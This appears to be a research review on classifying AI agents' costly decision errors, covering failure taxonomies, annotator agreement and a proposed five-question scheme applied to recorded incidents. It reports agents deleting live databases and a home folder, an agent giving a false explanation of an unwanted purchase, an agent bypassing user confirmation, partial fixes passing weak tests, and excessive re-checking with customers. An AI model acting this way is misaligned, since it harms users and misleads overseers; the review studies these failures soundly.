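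| | All facts right | Wrong action when all facts were right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong | Share of errors made with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV (TypeSafe AI) | 83% | 21% | 38% | 73% |
| Eikos-27B | 85% | 19% | 31% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 89% | 17% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 94% | 11% | 30% | 85% |

The last column makes misreading look less important than it is. GPT-6.1 had all the facts right 94% of the time, so if misreading made no difference, about 94% of its errors would have come at those moments. The actual share was 85%, which means the model was nearly three times as likely to act wrongly when it had a fact wrong. The share also rises among more accurate systems partly because they misread less often and so have fewer chances to make errors after misreading. But correcting every misread fact would still leave most of these systems'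 errors in place.

Some of the remaining errors may occur because the questions leave out a fact the model needs. Suppose two situations have the same answers to every question, but the right action is to open the fridge in one and go to the sink in the other. A model could answer every question correctly and still not know which action to take. Li and colleagues therefore call a set of questions sufficient only if, whenever situations share the same answers, at least one action is right in all of them. For most of the 19,663 moments, the questions are not guaranteed to be sufficient.

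Many systems tend to lack the same thing, whatever it is. Fourteen of the fast systems got more than half their actions right, yet on 141 of the moments all 14 had every fact right and chose wrongly. Random errors would have produced no such moments. GPT-6.1 chose correctly on 40% of the 141 moments.

### When the facts fix the answer

To rule out missing facts as the cause of bad choices, Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the facts determined the action. Each had four numbered rules and a default action, and the model had to apply the first rule whose condition held. A customer service procedure, for example, might start with "escalate if the account is locked" and then "refund if the parcel is lost". The log of earlier steps contained eight facts. Four mattered to the rules, and the other four each suggested a plausible but wrong action.

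| | Right action from the log | Right action from the facts alone | Right action from the log plus the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |

JEV and Qwen answered nearly all the factual questions correctly from the log, and they applied the rules almost perfectly when given a list of the facts, but they did worse when they had to do both at once. In 125 of its 251 errors, JEV skipped an earlier rule in favour of a later one whose condition also held. In 103 it followed one of the irrelevant facts, and in 23 it used the default when a rule applied.

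The remedy was to ask the model the factual questions first, then add its own answers to the log and ask for the action. This removed most of JEV's and Qwen's errors without giving them new information. Letting a short program apply the rules to the models' answers worked even better, raising JEV to 99.6% and Qwen to 98.7%. The extra step isn't always necessary. When JEV got a second try only if its confidence was below 0.7, it got one in 38% of situations and reached 93.2%.

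The remedy barely helped GPT-6.1. The model had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so it mostly chose badly because it had misread the log, and its own answers repeated the misreadings. Not all fast systems had this weakness. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time when given only the log.

The remedy was also much weaker outside these constructed situations. On a sample of 2,783 of the original moments, adding a system's own answers raised accuracy by only 2 to 5 percentage points for most of the fast systems and by 0.4 for GPT-6.1. Listing the questions without answers produced much of the fast systems' gain. Adding JEV's answers corrected 32% of the errors it made with all facts right, but also turned a few per cent of its correct choices, which were far more numerous, into errors.

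In the household tasks, JEV mostly needed a plan. Telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object before heating it, raised its accuracy by 16.3 points, while a list of the facts relevant to the decision added only 5.3 points. An incomplete list can even lower accuracy. When Gemma had seen one of the objects it needed but not another, a list of unsearched places led it to search when it should have fetched the object it had seen, and its accuracy in these cases fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

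Customer service tasks produced perhaps the clearest mismatch between agents' knowledge and their actions. Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Gemma and two other systems answered every factual question about the new record correctly but changed their action in only 22 to 57% of cases.

### Errors that cost nothing

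A wrong action can ruin a task or do no harm. Li and colleagues used exact lookahead in the three simulated environments to count how many extra steps each wrong action would add, and found that most added few or none. Among the 14 better fast systems, 86 to 90% of the errors in the household simulation added at most one step, as did 77 to 84% in the cooking game and 42 to 56% in the grid world. In the cooking game, 20% of the errors after a misread fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% after a correct reading.

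Some actions marked as errors had no regret, because the answer key listed only some of the best actions. Between 5% and 42% of the fast systems' "wrong" answers were optimal, depending on the system and the environment. Among the errors GPT-6.1 made with all the facts right, 34% were optimal in the household simulation, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. Its 85% in the earlier table therefore includes many actions that were as good as the listed answer. An incomplete key matters more as models improve, because they make fewer real errors and the false ones become a larger share of the total.

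GPT-6.1's caution also counted as error under the key. In the customer service tasks, it chose the key's action only 70.9% of the time, the lowest score among the six strongest systems. When the key called for an action such as changing a booking, which the customer had usually just confirmed, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases, compared with 2.8 to 7.0% for four of the other systems. In another 5.3%, it looked something up again. Together, these checks made up 80% of its errors on these tasks.

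The official actions came from successful runs, so any extra check counted as wrong even if it did no harm. Many of these replies may still have been over-asking, because a customer who has just confirmed a change will rarely correct it when asked again. But the regret from over-asking is a minute of the customer's time, which is far less than the regret from a wrong booking. GPT-6.1 was also more accurate than the same four systems when the right step was to reply. An evaluator would need to weigh the checks against the mistakes they prevent before deciding whether the caution was excessive.

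### Agents that write out their reasons

Agents that run shops or edit databases usually reason in writing before they act, so JEV's trouble combining facts may affect them less. GPT-6.1's results suggest this, as do the smaller residuals of GPT-5.5 and Flash Lite with reasoning and the smaller gap in the grid world. The results for fast systems apply more directly to agents that hand routine choices to a fast model to save money. JEV cost 13 cents per 1,000 decisions, and GPT-6.1 cost about 73 times as much.

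Written reasoning doesn't prevent bad choices on longer tasks. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explain every order in writing. The models could detect problems such as port congestion, a failing supplier or a surge in demand only through noisy signs. A separate model read the explanations and noted which problems they mentioned.

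Deb and Krishnan compared each agent's costs with those of two programs. The simple one always orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores all the signs. The other sees the same signs as the agent, calculates the probability of each problem and picks the cheapest response it can find. The score is

**skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the better program)**

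In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the better program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Sonnet saved $562 and the better program saved $2,169, so Sonnet's skill was $562 / $2,169 = 0.26.

| | Problems named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
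| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were almost equally good at identifying problems, usually within a week, but their costs differed widely. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than a rule that ignored every sign.

The agents underreacted to some disruptions and overreacted to others. In one run, Sonnet had no stock left but ordered nothing because it was counting on 104 units in transit, even though it had identified the port congestion holding them up. It went four weeks without stock, which cost $660 to $823 a week. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by paying for air freight, fixing its shipping rate for four weeks and ordering 80 units, though it sold about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way, and the costs continued after the canal reopened.

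These results don't show that the choice of action was the only problem. Naming congestion is easier than forecasting how long it will last, and a wrong forecast is a belief error that the separate model would not have detected. Sonnet's mistake about the 104 units can also count as a belief error, since it was wrong about when they would arrive. The better program also had the exact probabilities behind each problem, whereas the models had only a description in words.

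A shortage can follow a correct diagnosis without the agent having made an error. Sonnet ran short in 34% of the troubled weeks it had diagnosed correctly and in only 19% of those it had missed. The rate was higher after correct diagnoses because severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to empty the shelves.

### What a split can't show about the cause

These methods compare a model's answers or activations with its actions. A model can answer a factual question correctly without having used the fact when it chose. In three of the grid world decisions, gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall but, when asked separately, answered that the way was blocked. The question may have made it check something it had ignored when it moved. Conversely, a model that misreads a fact and then acts wrongly might have made the same choice even if it had read the fact correctly.

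Examining a model's activations doesn't settle why it chooses badly when it has the facts. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), three open models played repeated games against opponents with fixed strategies, answering each round with a single letter. A simple classifier estimated the opponent's strategy from the model's activations. The best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

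So the activations contained enough information to play better. But the classifier was trained on the opponents' true strategies, so it could have found a pattern that the model never used. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations to suggest a different opponent. The model's play moved towards what that opponent called for in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the information had a weak influence on the choice. Writing the estimates into the prompt changed the models' play more but did not reliably increase their winnings.

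Okcu and colleagues also found that text had more influence than direct edits to activations. They could predict from certain activations how settled gpt-oss-20b was on a move, but pushing those activations towards another move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Adding one sentence that said the model's second choice was correct changed its preferred move in at least 90% of cases, unless the model was already more than 95% sure. Changes in the model's preferred move during ordinary reasoning had little to do with corrected facts. Of the 682 changes in the runs they examined, only 14 came with a change in whether any of the model's six factual reports was right.

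Experiments that change the input are more useful for choosing a repair, though they don't reveal the internal mechanism either. For situations where the facts determine the answer, Li and colleagues rewrote the log in several ways without changing the relevant facts. Plainer wording made almost no difference to JEV's accuracy. Moving the decisive evidence to the end raised it by 7.9 points, and removing the irrelevant facts raised it by 7.8. For Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, removing the irrelevant facts alone raised accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4%.

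## Which classification schemes exist, and do people apply them consistently?

Separating wrong beliefs from bad choices takes extra questions or experiments. Someone with a thousand failed runs and no time for either usually sorts the runs into categories based on what the logs show. Researchers have published many lists of such categories since 2025. They designed most of these lists for debugging, so the categories describe what broke, and few describe how much the error worsened the outcome.

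### How researchers build a scheme

Researchers develop most schemes by reading logs first and then deriving categories from them, a method sociologists call grounded theory. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) applied it to failed runs from three quite different settings: a simulated shop's customer service desk, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and a team of agents working with web pages and files.

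Three annotators read the runs step by step. Whenever an agent failed to make progress, they noted the step, briefly described what had happened, and gave the reason. They reused earlier descriptions where they could and merged related ones into broader categories. For example, "left out the order number" and "sent a name where the tool wanted a number" would both be classed as invalid tool calls. They stopped when new runs showed nothing new, by which point they had nine categories.

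They then froze the definitions and labelled the remaining runs, including 45 from two older collections. The finished set has 170 failed runs and took 62.5 hours to label, or about 22 minutes per run.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had used the same method on 150 runs by teams of agents. Most later schemes cite the resulting scheme, MAST. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, listed 18 kinds of failure in four groups. After further merging, MAST has 14 in three groups.

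The last stage is to test whether different people apply the labels in the same way. Several annotators label the same runs without consulting each other, and the researchers measure inter-annotator agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is very common. If two annotators each mark 90% of steps as "fine" at random, without reading them, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the steps.

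Barke and colleagues had three annotators label the same 30 runs and got an average κ of 0.89. Based on how often each label occurs in their data, two annotators would agree by chance on about 18% of runs, so this κ means that they typically gave the same label to about 27 of the 30.

### What the labels describe

An annotator using MAST reads a whole run and marks every kind of failure in it. The failures fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. Examples include repeating a finished step, failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, and approving a wrong answer. Some of these failures can occur only with at least two agents, so *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) warns against comparing systems by their MAST labels without considering how much their agents communicate.

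Barke and colleagues' scheme, AgentRx, gives each run a single label for its critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. This leaves out many failures. Annotators marked 295 in the 44 web-and-file runs, or nearly seven per run. The nine categories include misreading a tool's output, inventing information and departing from the plan. Some categories aren't errors by the agent, such as an unreachable service or a request for which no tool existed.

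The mix of labels depends heavily on where the runs came from. Requests with missing information caused 33% of the critical failures in the customer service runs but none in the web-and-file runs. Safety rules and blocked access caused 20.5% of the critical failures in the web-and-file runs and none in the other two original settings. A list of the most common agent failures therefore mostly reflects which agents the researchers collected.

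Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labelled every error they found at each step of 148 runs, 841 in total. They group their error types into three areas: reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, similarly divide ten types into reasoning, control-flow and action failures. Overlooking an earlier message is a reasoning failure, continuing after finishing the task is a control-flow failure, and calling a tool incorrectly is an action failure.

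These categories are based on where an error appeared, which may not explain why the agent made it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents, covering seven models in three harnesses. In 57.9% of the runs, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misinterpreted information available to it, which Zhao and colleagues call an epistemic error. Another 32.8% of the failures came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% from the environment or other causes. The most common of the nine error types was the false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or the computer, at 30.7%.

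"Epistemic" here covers not only wrong beliefs but also cases where an agent has read a requirement and neglects it. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, also sorts failures by their reason, but its categories are the abilities the agent lacked.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, come closer to classifying decisions. In their scheme, the right decision at any point is to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. For example, an agent should ask when two meetings match "reschedule the meeting", and confirm before it deletes a billing profile. When a run has gone wrong, they record the kind of mistake separately from its impact, which can be an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, an unnecessary cost or none.

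In the newest approach, a model builds the categories. In *Taxi*, Dar (2026) tried this on runs of four agents checking security warnings in software. A fast decision model scored 11,760 sampled steps for signs of a local mistake, meaning one visible in the step and its surroundings. It then sorted the 594 highest-scoring steps into groups, and a language model wrote the descriptions. This produced 28 categories in four families and took less than 15 minutes of computing.

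Dar reports how often each family occurs per 1,000 steps. DeepSeek R1 drew a conclusion from a failed or empty search 5.6 times per 1,000 steps, while none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's categorised steps did so. These rates help compare agents whose runs differ in length. But the cut-off determines the overall rate, because 594 out of 11,760 steps is about 50 per 1,000 however many mistakes the agents made. Dar describes the figures as lower bounds.

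| Scheme | What gets a label | How it divides failures | Categories | Data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST (Cemri and colleagues) | Whole run, several labels allowed | Design, teamwork, checking | 14 | 150 runs coded to build it | κ 0.88 on 15 runs, 0.79 on new systems |
| TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues) | Every faulty step | Reasoning, execution, planning | About 20 | 148 runs | Described as high, on 63 runs |
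| AgentRx (Barke and colleagues) | One critical step per run | What went wrong | 9 | 170 failed runs | κ 0.89 on 30 runs |
| AgentAtlas (Mazaheri and Mazaheri) | Decisions and runs | Right kind of decision, mistake, impact | 6 decisions, 9 failure types | 1,342 synthetic items | No human check |
| *Failure as a Process* (Zhao and colleagues) | One decisive error per run | Why the agent erred | 9 | 1,184 failed runs | κ 0.83 for the cause |
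| *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi and colleagues) | One decisive step per run | Reasoning, control flow, action | 10 | Successful runs with planted errors | Type known from the planting |
| Taxi (Dar) | Single steps | Patterns found by a model | 28 in one test | 594 suspicious steps | No human check |

### One failed run under three schemes

Suppose a company asks two agents to book a refundable hotel room for under $200. At step 4, the research agent opens the hotel's page, which offers a non-refundable room for $180 and a refundable one for $195. At step 5, it tells the booking agent that the $180 room is refundable. At step 8, the booking agent sees "no refunds" on the payment page and pays anyway. At step 9, it checks the dates and price on the confirmation but not the refund terms, and reports success. The company later cancels the trip and loses $180.

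| Scheme | Likely labels | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Disobeyed the task specification; incomplete verification | The misread page |
| AgentRx | Misinterpretation of tool output, at step 5 | The warning at step 8 and the poor check at step 9 |
| AgentAtlas | Acted at step 8 when it should have confirmed; mistake: misread observation; impact: unnecessary cost | The amount, and the $195 room |

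All of these labels are defensible, but they lead to different repairs. Someone with the MAST labels would probably add a better final check, which would have run too late to stop the payment. The AgentRx label leads to work on how the research agent reads pages. The AgentAtlas decision label suggests a rule requiring the agent to get approval before any payment it can't reverse, which would have prevented this loss and might also prevent others with different causes.

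Annotators using the same scheme could also disagree. "Recover" fits step 8 as well as "confirm" does, since the booking agent could have gone back and taken the other room. The company has lost money and has the wrong booking, so either "unnecessary cost" or "wrong final state" would fit equally well.

None of the labels measures the size of the regret. If the company cancels one trip in five, the refundable room costs 0.8 × $195 = $156 on average, so booking the $180 non-refundable room has an ex ante regret of $24. A group booking at ten times the price would have an ex ante regret of $240 but the same labels. If the company never cancels trips, the $180 room is cheaper, though it still isn't what the company asked for.

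### How far the agreement figures can be trusted

A κ between 0.8 and 0.9 is high, but the tests behind these figures are small. With 30 runs, the 95% interval for one pair of annotators is roughly 0.77 to 1. Those runs came from the three settings Barke and colleagues had used to develop their categories, and none came from the 45 runs they added later. Cemri and colleagues did test MAST on systems they had not used to build it, and κ fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The lower figure is a better guide to what a team can expect when applying MAST to its own agents.

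Zhao and colleagues' test was much larger because two people labelled every failed run. Their agreement was high (κ = 0.83), but both worked from labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, and they may have agreed partly because neither changed the draft. The κ is still informative because the people checked the evidence and made the final decision. Labelling a sample without drafts would show how much of the agreement comes from the model.

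Some of the definitions also overlap. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, a "false premise" means acting on an unverified assumption, and a "premature action" means acting before basic verification. The unchecked guess behind the PocketOS deletion fits both. The annotators agreed so often that they evidently had a way of choosing, but someone using only the published definitions might choose differently. False premises are eight times as common as premature actions in this data, so a different rule for cases that fit both could change the ranking of causes.

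Models now do much of the labelling, because few teams can spend 22 minutes on every failed run. Cemri and colleagues' model annotator matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, presumably because most of the 14 failures are absent from any one run, so two annotators would often agree on "absent" by chance. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5% exact agreement on each run's main label. Choosing one main label from 14 is harder than saying yes or no to each, so the lower percentage doesn't mean this labelling was worse.

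Other results are less reassuring. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several model judges given the same answers and definitions still disagreed on detailed failure labels. When Deshpande and colleagues asked models to find and classify the errors in agent runs, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks. That was in 2025, and current models would probably do better. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that a model's labels can also change substantially if, instead of choosing from a list, the model describes the problem in its own words and the researchers match the description to a label afterwards.

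Schemes that share a name may not share categories. Mazaheri and Mazaheri write that they adopted AgentRx's nine categories with minor changes in wording. But their list includes looping and trusting malicious content, which aren't on Barke and colleagues' list, and it has no category for system failures or blocked access. They cite a version of AgentRx with 115 runs, so the list may have changed since. Pooling counts from the two papers would combine different categories.

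The right label can also depend on whom the agent represents. MAST treats withholding information from another agent as a failure, which makes sense inside a team. But a seller's agent in Project Deal was right to keep its lowest price secret. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts MAST for agents with different principals, and notes that the same act can be loyal to one principal and a failure for another. An annotator who doesn't know which principal to consider can't label such an act consistently.

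### Successful runs that waste effort

Barke and colleagues label only failed runs, as does *Ask Your Advisor*, and Zhao and colleagues assign causes only to failed runs. But an agent can complete its task and still make a regret-like error, such as buying the right part at too high a price.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for weak decisions in 1,136 successful runs, in which coding agents fixed a software bug and passed the tests. For each bug, they merged several other successful runs into a map of known solutions. They scored each run on how closely it followed the map and on how sensibly it moved between exploring, editing and testing. They classed the 122 runs with low scores (10.7%) as "lucky passes".

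| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Many disorganised attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that passed because the tests missed the gap | 41 |
| Short run with no testing | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

In lucky passes, each instance of blindly repeating a failed action wasted an average of 11.4 steps, compared with 2.7 in the runs with the best scores. The partial fixes may do more harm in the end, because they leave the user with a bug that everyone believes is gone.

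Pass rates don't show these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9%, and only 0.5% of those passes were lucky. GPT-4o ranked last of eight models by pass rate but third by the quality of its successful runs, though its third place may partly reflect which bugs it fixed.

The share of lucky passes is less certain than these figures suggest. Sahoo and colleagues report a κ of 0.933, but it measures whether annotators agreed that a step was exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping, not whether they would call the same runs lucky. The lucky label depends on a cut-off of 47 out of 100, which the researchers took from a related score tuned to separate passing runs from failing ones. The share also includes 15 runs with a valid but unusual approach, which may contain no error. Without them, it falls to 9.4%.

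Labelling successful runs also shows which errors matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly approved faulty work in 94% of its failed runs but also in 50% of its successful runs, so the error is a weaker sign of failure than the first figure alone suggests. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%, which makes the error a much better warning sign in that model. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. These runs differed from failed ones in that the agents recovered, usually within about five steps.

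Some waste is too small to notice in any one run. At the company where Dar works, agents kept looking up the same unchanging fact about its computer systems. Each lookup wasted little and none caused a run to fail, but there were thousands of them. Dar's colleagues found the pattern because Taxi groups similar steps from all runs, successful or not.

### Cost and alternatives

A few of the schemes record something about the consequences of errors. Deshpande and colleagues rated every error as low, medium or high impact, and the ratings change which errors look important. Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of all errors, but about 44% of errors in the group that includes them were low impact. Failures of outside services were rare but could ruin a whole run.

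Zhao and colleagues counted the steps an agent took after its run could no longer succeed. The most common behaviour was running checks that could no longer change the outcome, which occurred in 28% of failed runs and accounted for 15% of the wasted steps. Trying to repair the wrong problem occurred in 24% of failed runs but accounted for 39% of the wasted steps. A team that wanted to save computing time should therefore work on mistaken repairs first. However, steps only roughly measure the computing time used, and they don't include what the principal lost because the task failed.

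Fewer schemes name what the agent should have done. AgentAtlas names a kind of action, such as asking or confirming. Sahoo and colleagues go further by mapping routes that worked for other agents, which lets them show where a run left the map. Labels in the other schemes usually describe the fault. The label "misread the page", for example, doesn't record that a $195 room was available, and nobody can calculate regret without knowing the alternative.

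People who build these schemes have a good reason to focus on causes. Whoever repairs an agent needs to know what broke, and the repair is often the same whatever the loss. In another of Dar's cases, many unrelated runs failed because an access token for an outside service was no longer valid. The remedy was a new token, however much each failure had cost.

The harm from a mistake also depends on where the agent works. A mistaken deletion does far less harm at a company with good backups. Mazaheri and Mazaheri separate the mistake from its impact because the same mistake can have different consequences in different contexts. If a public benchmark gave each category a fixed harm score, that score would be wrong for nearly everyone who used it.

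This is a convincing reason to leave dollar amounts out of a shared list of categories. It applies less to a company evaluating its own agent, which knows its prices and backups and has to decide which fault to fix first. It also doesn't explain why annotators don't record the alternative. In the hotel example, the $195 room was on the page the agent opened at step 4, and an annotator who spent 22 minutes reading the run would have seen it.

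## How should a costly decision be classified for evaluation?

An evaluator can record what a label such as "misread the page" leaves out by asking five separate questions about each costly decision. The questions below combine distinctions from decision theory, agent debugging, medicine and insurance. They are not a standard, and nobody has tested whether different people would answer them the same way.

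| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| By what standard was the choice worse? | Dominated; worse ex ante; worse only ex post |
| What was the source of the error? | The agent did not find out, misread, chose badly, carried out its choice wrongly or did not recover |
| How large was the loss? | An amount or a range, both as expected at the time and as it turned out |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, partly or no, and who could do it |
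| Who bears it, and would they notice? | The principal, the operator or someone else; at once, later or never |

An evaluator can also answer "unknown" to any question. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which covers 487 public incidents, marks a field as missing when the source doesn't establish it. Its analysis excludes financial losses because too few reports gave usable figures, so evaluators working from public reports should expect that the size of a loss will often be unknown.

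Medicine already grades errors by their consequences. NCC MERP (2022), a US council of health organisations, uses nine categories for medication errors. Category A is a situation that could cause an error, and B is an error that never reached the patient. C and D are errors that reached the patient but did no harm. E to H cover harm of increasing seriousness, and I is an error that may have contributed to a death. The grade doesn't describe the cause. *Two Decades of Coordinating Medication Safety Efforts* (NCC MERP, 2015) describes a companion taxonomy with separate fields for the type of error, its causes and any contributing factors.

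A single scale has to rank different kinds of harm against each other. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' harmful actions from 0 to 6. An irreversible action that affects only the user gets a 3, and any effect on another person gets at least a 4. A harmful calendar invitation to an outsider therefore scores higher than the permanent deletion of all the user's files. Evaluators would disagree about that ranking. If a classification records who bears the loss separately from whether it can be undone, each evaluator can decide how to weigh the two.

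The last question covers whether anyone notices the error, because people can correct only the errors they see. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) applies this idea to text-recognition software. It assigns a severity of 0.25 to an obvious error that the reader can correct from context and 0.5 to a plausible wrong word that the reader may not notice. The difference can be much larger for repeated purchases. An overcharge of $5 on a weekly order costs $5 if the principal spots it in the first week and $260 if nobody spots it for a year.

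### The order of the questions

1. Write down what the principal wanted and name a feasible alternative that would have served it better. If the evidence doesn't support one, stop and record "no regret shown".
2. Compare the two options using only what the agent knew when it chose, and record whether the choice was dominated or worse ex ante. If the alternative looks better only because of later events, record "ex post only" and skip the next step, because the agent chose soundly.
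3. Find the source of the error.
4. Estimate the loss the agent should have expected and the loss that followed.
5. Establish who could have undone the result, and for how long.
6. Record who bore the loss and when they would have noticed it without an investigation.

As in any two-pass review, the labeller should check for ex post losses last, after learning how the run ended.

According to *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), nobody can separately judge a choice embedded in a model's reasoning until they have identified its alternatives and the criterion for comparing them, which is the reason for the stopping rule. "The agent could have asked before deleting the volume" names an alternative if the log shows that the agent had a way to ask, while "the agent should have been more careful" names none. The NCC MERP (2001) flowchart can also end early, since answering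 "no" to its first question, whether an actual error occurred, leads straight to category A. However, "no regret shown" doesn't mean that the agent chose well, because the log may be missing the offer or warning that would have revealed a better option.

People may also disagree about what the principal wanted. Suppose a shop's agent gives a regular customer a 25% discount. This is a mistake if the owner wants profit this month, but it may be right if the owner wants the customer to come back. The labeller should classify the decision under both goals. If it is a mistake under both, the disagreement doesn't matter. If the verdicts differ, the labeller should mark the decision as disputed and count it separately from the errors. Ideally, the owner puts their priorities in writing before the run, because they may remember them differently after losing money.

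A fixed rule for the right answer doesn't settle such disagreements. Zeng and colleagues used fixed rules to label decisions in scientific research. When a separate model answered 60 of the cases without seeing the labels, its answers matched the labels in only 15. The model may have chosen badly, but a labeller shouldn't assume that a consistent rule captures what a principal would want.

The labeller can look for the source of the error by checking, in order, whether the agent had the facts it needed, read them correctly, chose well given that reading, did what it had chosen to do, and, if the result went wrong, repaired the damage while it still could. The earliest failure is the main source, and the labeller lists any others beside it. For example, when GPT-5.6 set out to make a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder, it carried out a harmless choice wrongly.

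When there are several causes, the labeller can ask whether correcting each one alone would have prevented the loss. This test fails if two causes are each sufficient. Suppose an agent picks a supplier that delivers too late, both because it misread the deadline and because it compared only prices. Correcting either fault alone would leave the choice unchanged, so the labeller should list both and note that both need fixing. The test can also fail when harm builds up over many events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that nobody could say whether a single interaction had made the difference in cases of gradual psychological harm or accumulating deepfakes. Its framework caught the deepfake case only after the interactions were assessed together.

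When the classification of some errors is disputed, an evaluator can still give a useful count by reporting the range of results that different labels would produce. Kumar and colleagues, for example, flagged 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable. Of the incidents they attributed to an agent's action, 33% had caused real harm. That figure was 32% without the debatable records, and 27% and 42% when they were reassigned in the most extreme ways.

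A clear procedure doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 participants used NCC MERP's nine categories to classify 27 scenarios. Agreement was moderately good (κ = 0.61), and participants who had a flowchart agreed no better than those who had only the list. When similar categories were merged, leaving six, κ rose to 0.74, although the uncertainty ranges for the two values overlap. A team trying the five questions should therefore have several people label the same runs, then merge the sources they can't tell apart.

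Models can do some of the labelling, but they may all miss the same cases. Three model judges using Owiredu-Ashley's scale agreed closely with one another and with a rule-based program. Yet all three missed every case in which an agent's harmful actions became more serious from one step to the next, because they graded only the single worst action.

### Four recorded cases

These classifications use the facts reported about each incident, and several of the answers are unknown.

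| | Standard | Source | Size of the loss | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it, and would they notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused $100 offer for Irn-Bru | Probably ex ante | Unknown: did not find out or chose badly | At most $85 | Yes, while the buyer was still interested | The shop; probably never |
| Bike sold for $38 | Ex post; ex ante unknown | Probably chose badly | About $27, in an experiment | After a handover, only if the buyer agreed | The seller; probably never |
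| 72 unwanted eggs | Ex ante | Unknown | At most the price of four cartons | Yes, before checkout; unknown afterwards | The shopper; on delivery |
| PocketOS database | Ex ante | Did not find out | Over a day of disruption; no dollar figure | Not by the agent or the owner, but the hosting company restored it | PocketOS, its customers and people collecting cars; within a day |

Refusing the Irn-Bru offer wasn't dominated, because buying the drinks meant risking $15 on a customer who might have been joking. Leaving aside delivery and handling, the purchase was worthwhile if the chance that the customer would pay was above 15%, or a lower threshold if the shop could have sold the drinks to someone else. Claudius could also have asked for a firm order, which would have taken little effort. The source of the error is less clear, because Claudius either failed to look up the $15 price or knew it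 and chose badly.

Haiku sold the bike for $38 in a market where nobody handed over any goods, so no seller lost the $27. Kumar and colleagues separate realised harm from demonstrated harm, and by that distinction the bike loss is demonstrated. They count a Replit agent's reported deletion of a live database as realised. They count a flaw that researchers showed in Microsoft 365 Copilot as demonstrated, because there was no record of harm to a customer. A demonstrated loss still helps predict what an agent would do in a real market, but an evaluator shouldn't add it to money that people have lost.

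It is also hard to say whether Haiku's price was an error ex ante. The same buyer paid more, $65, in another negotiation, but that sale doesn't show what Haiku should have expected in its own.

The agent's shopping list didn't include eggs, so leaving them out would have been cheaper and closer to the request. The purchase would have been dominated if the household had no use for eggs, but some may have been eaten. The source of the error is unknown because the agent's explanation was false. The loss was easy to prevent because the shopper apparently reviewed the cart before paying. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent that bypassed the user's confirmation. Without that confirmation, a shopper can't catch the mistake before paying.

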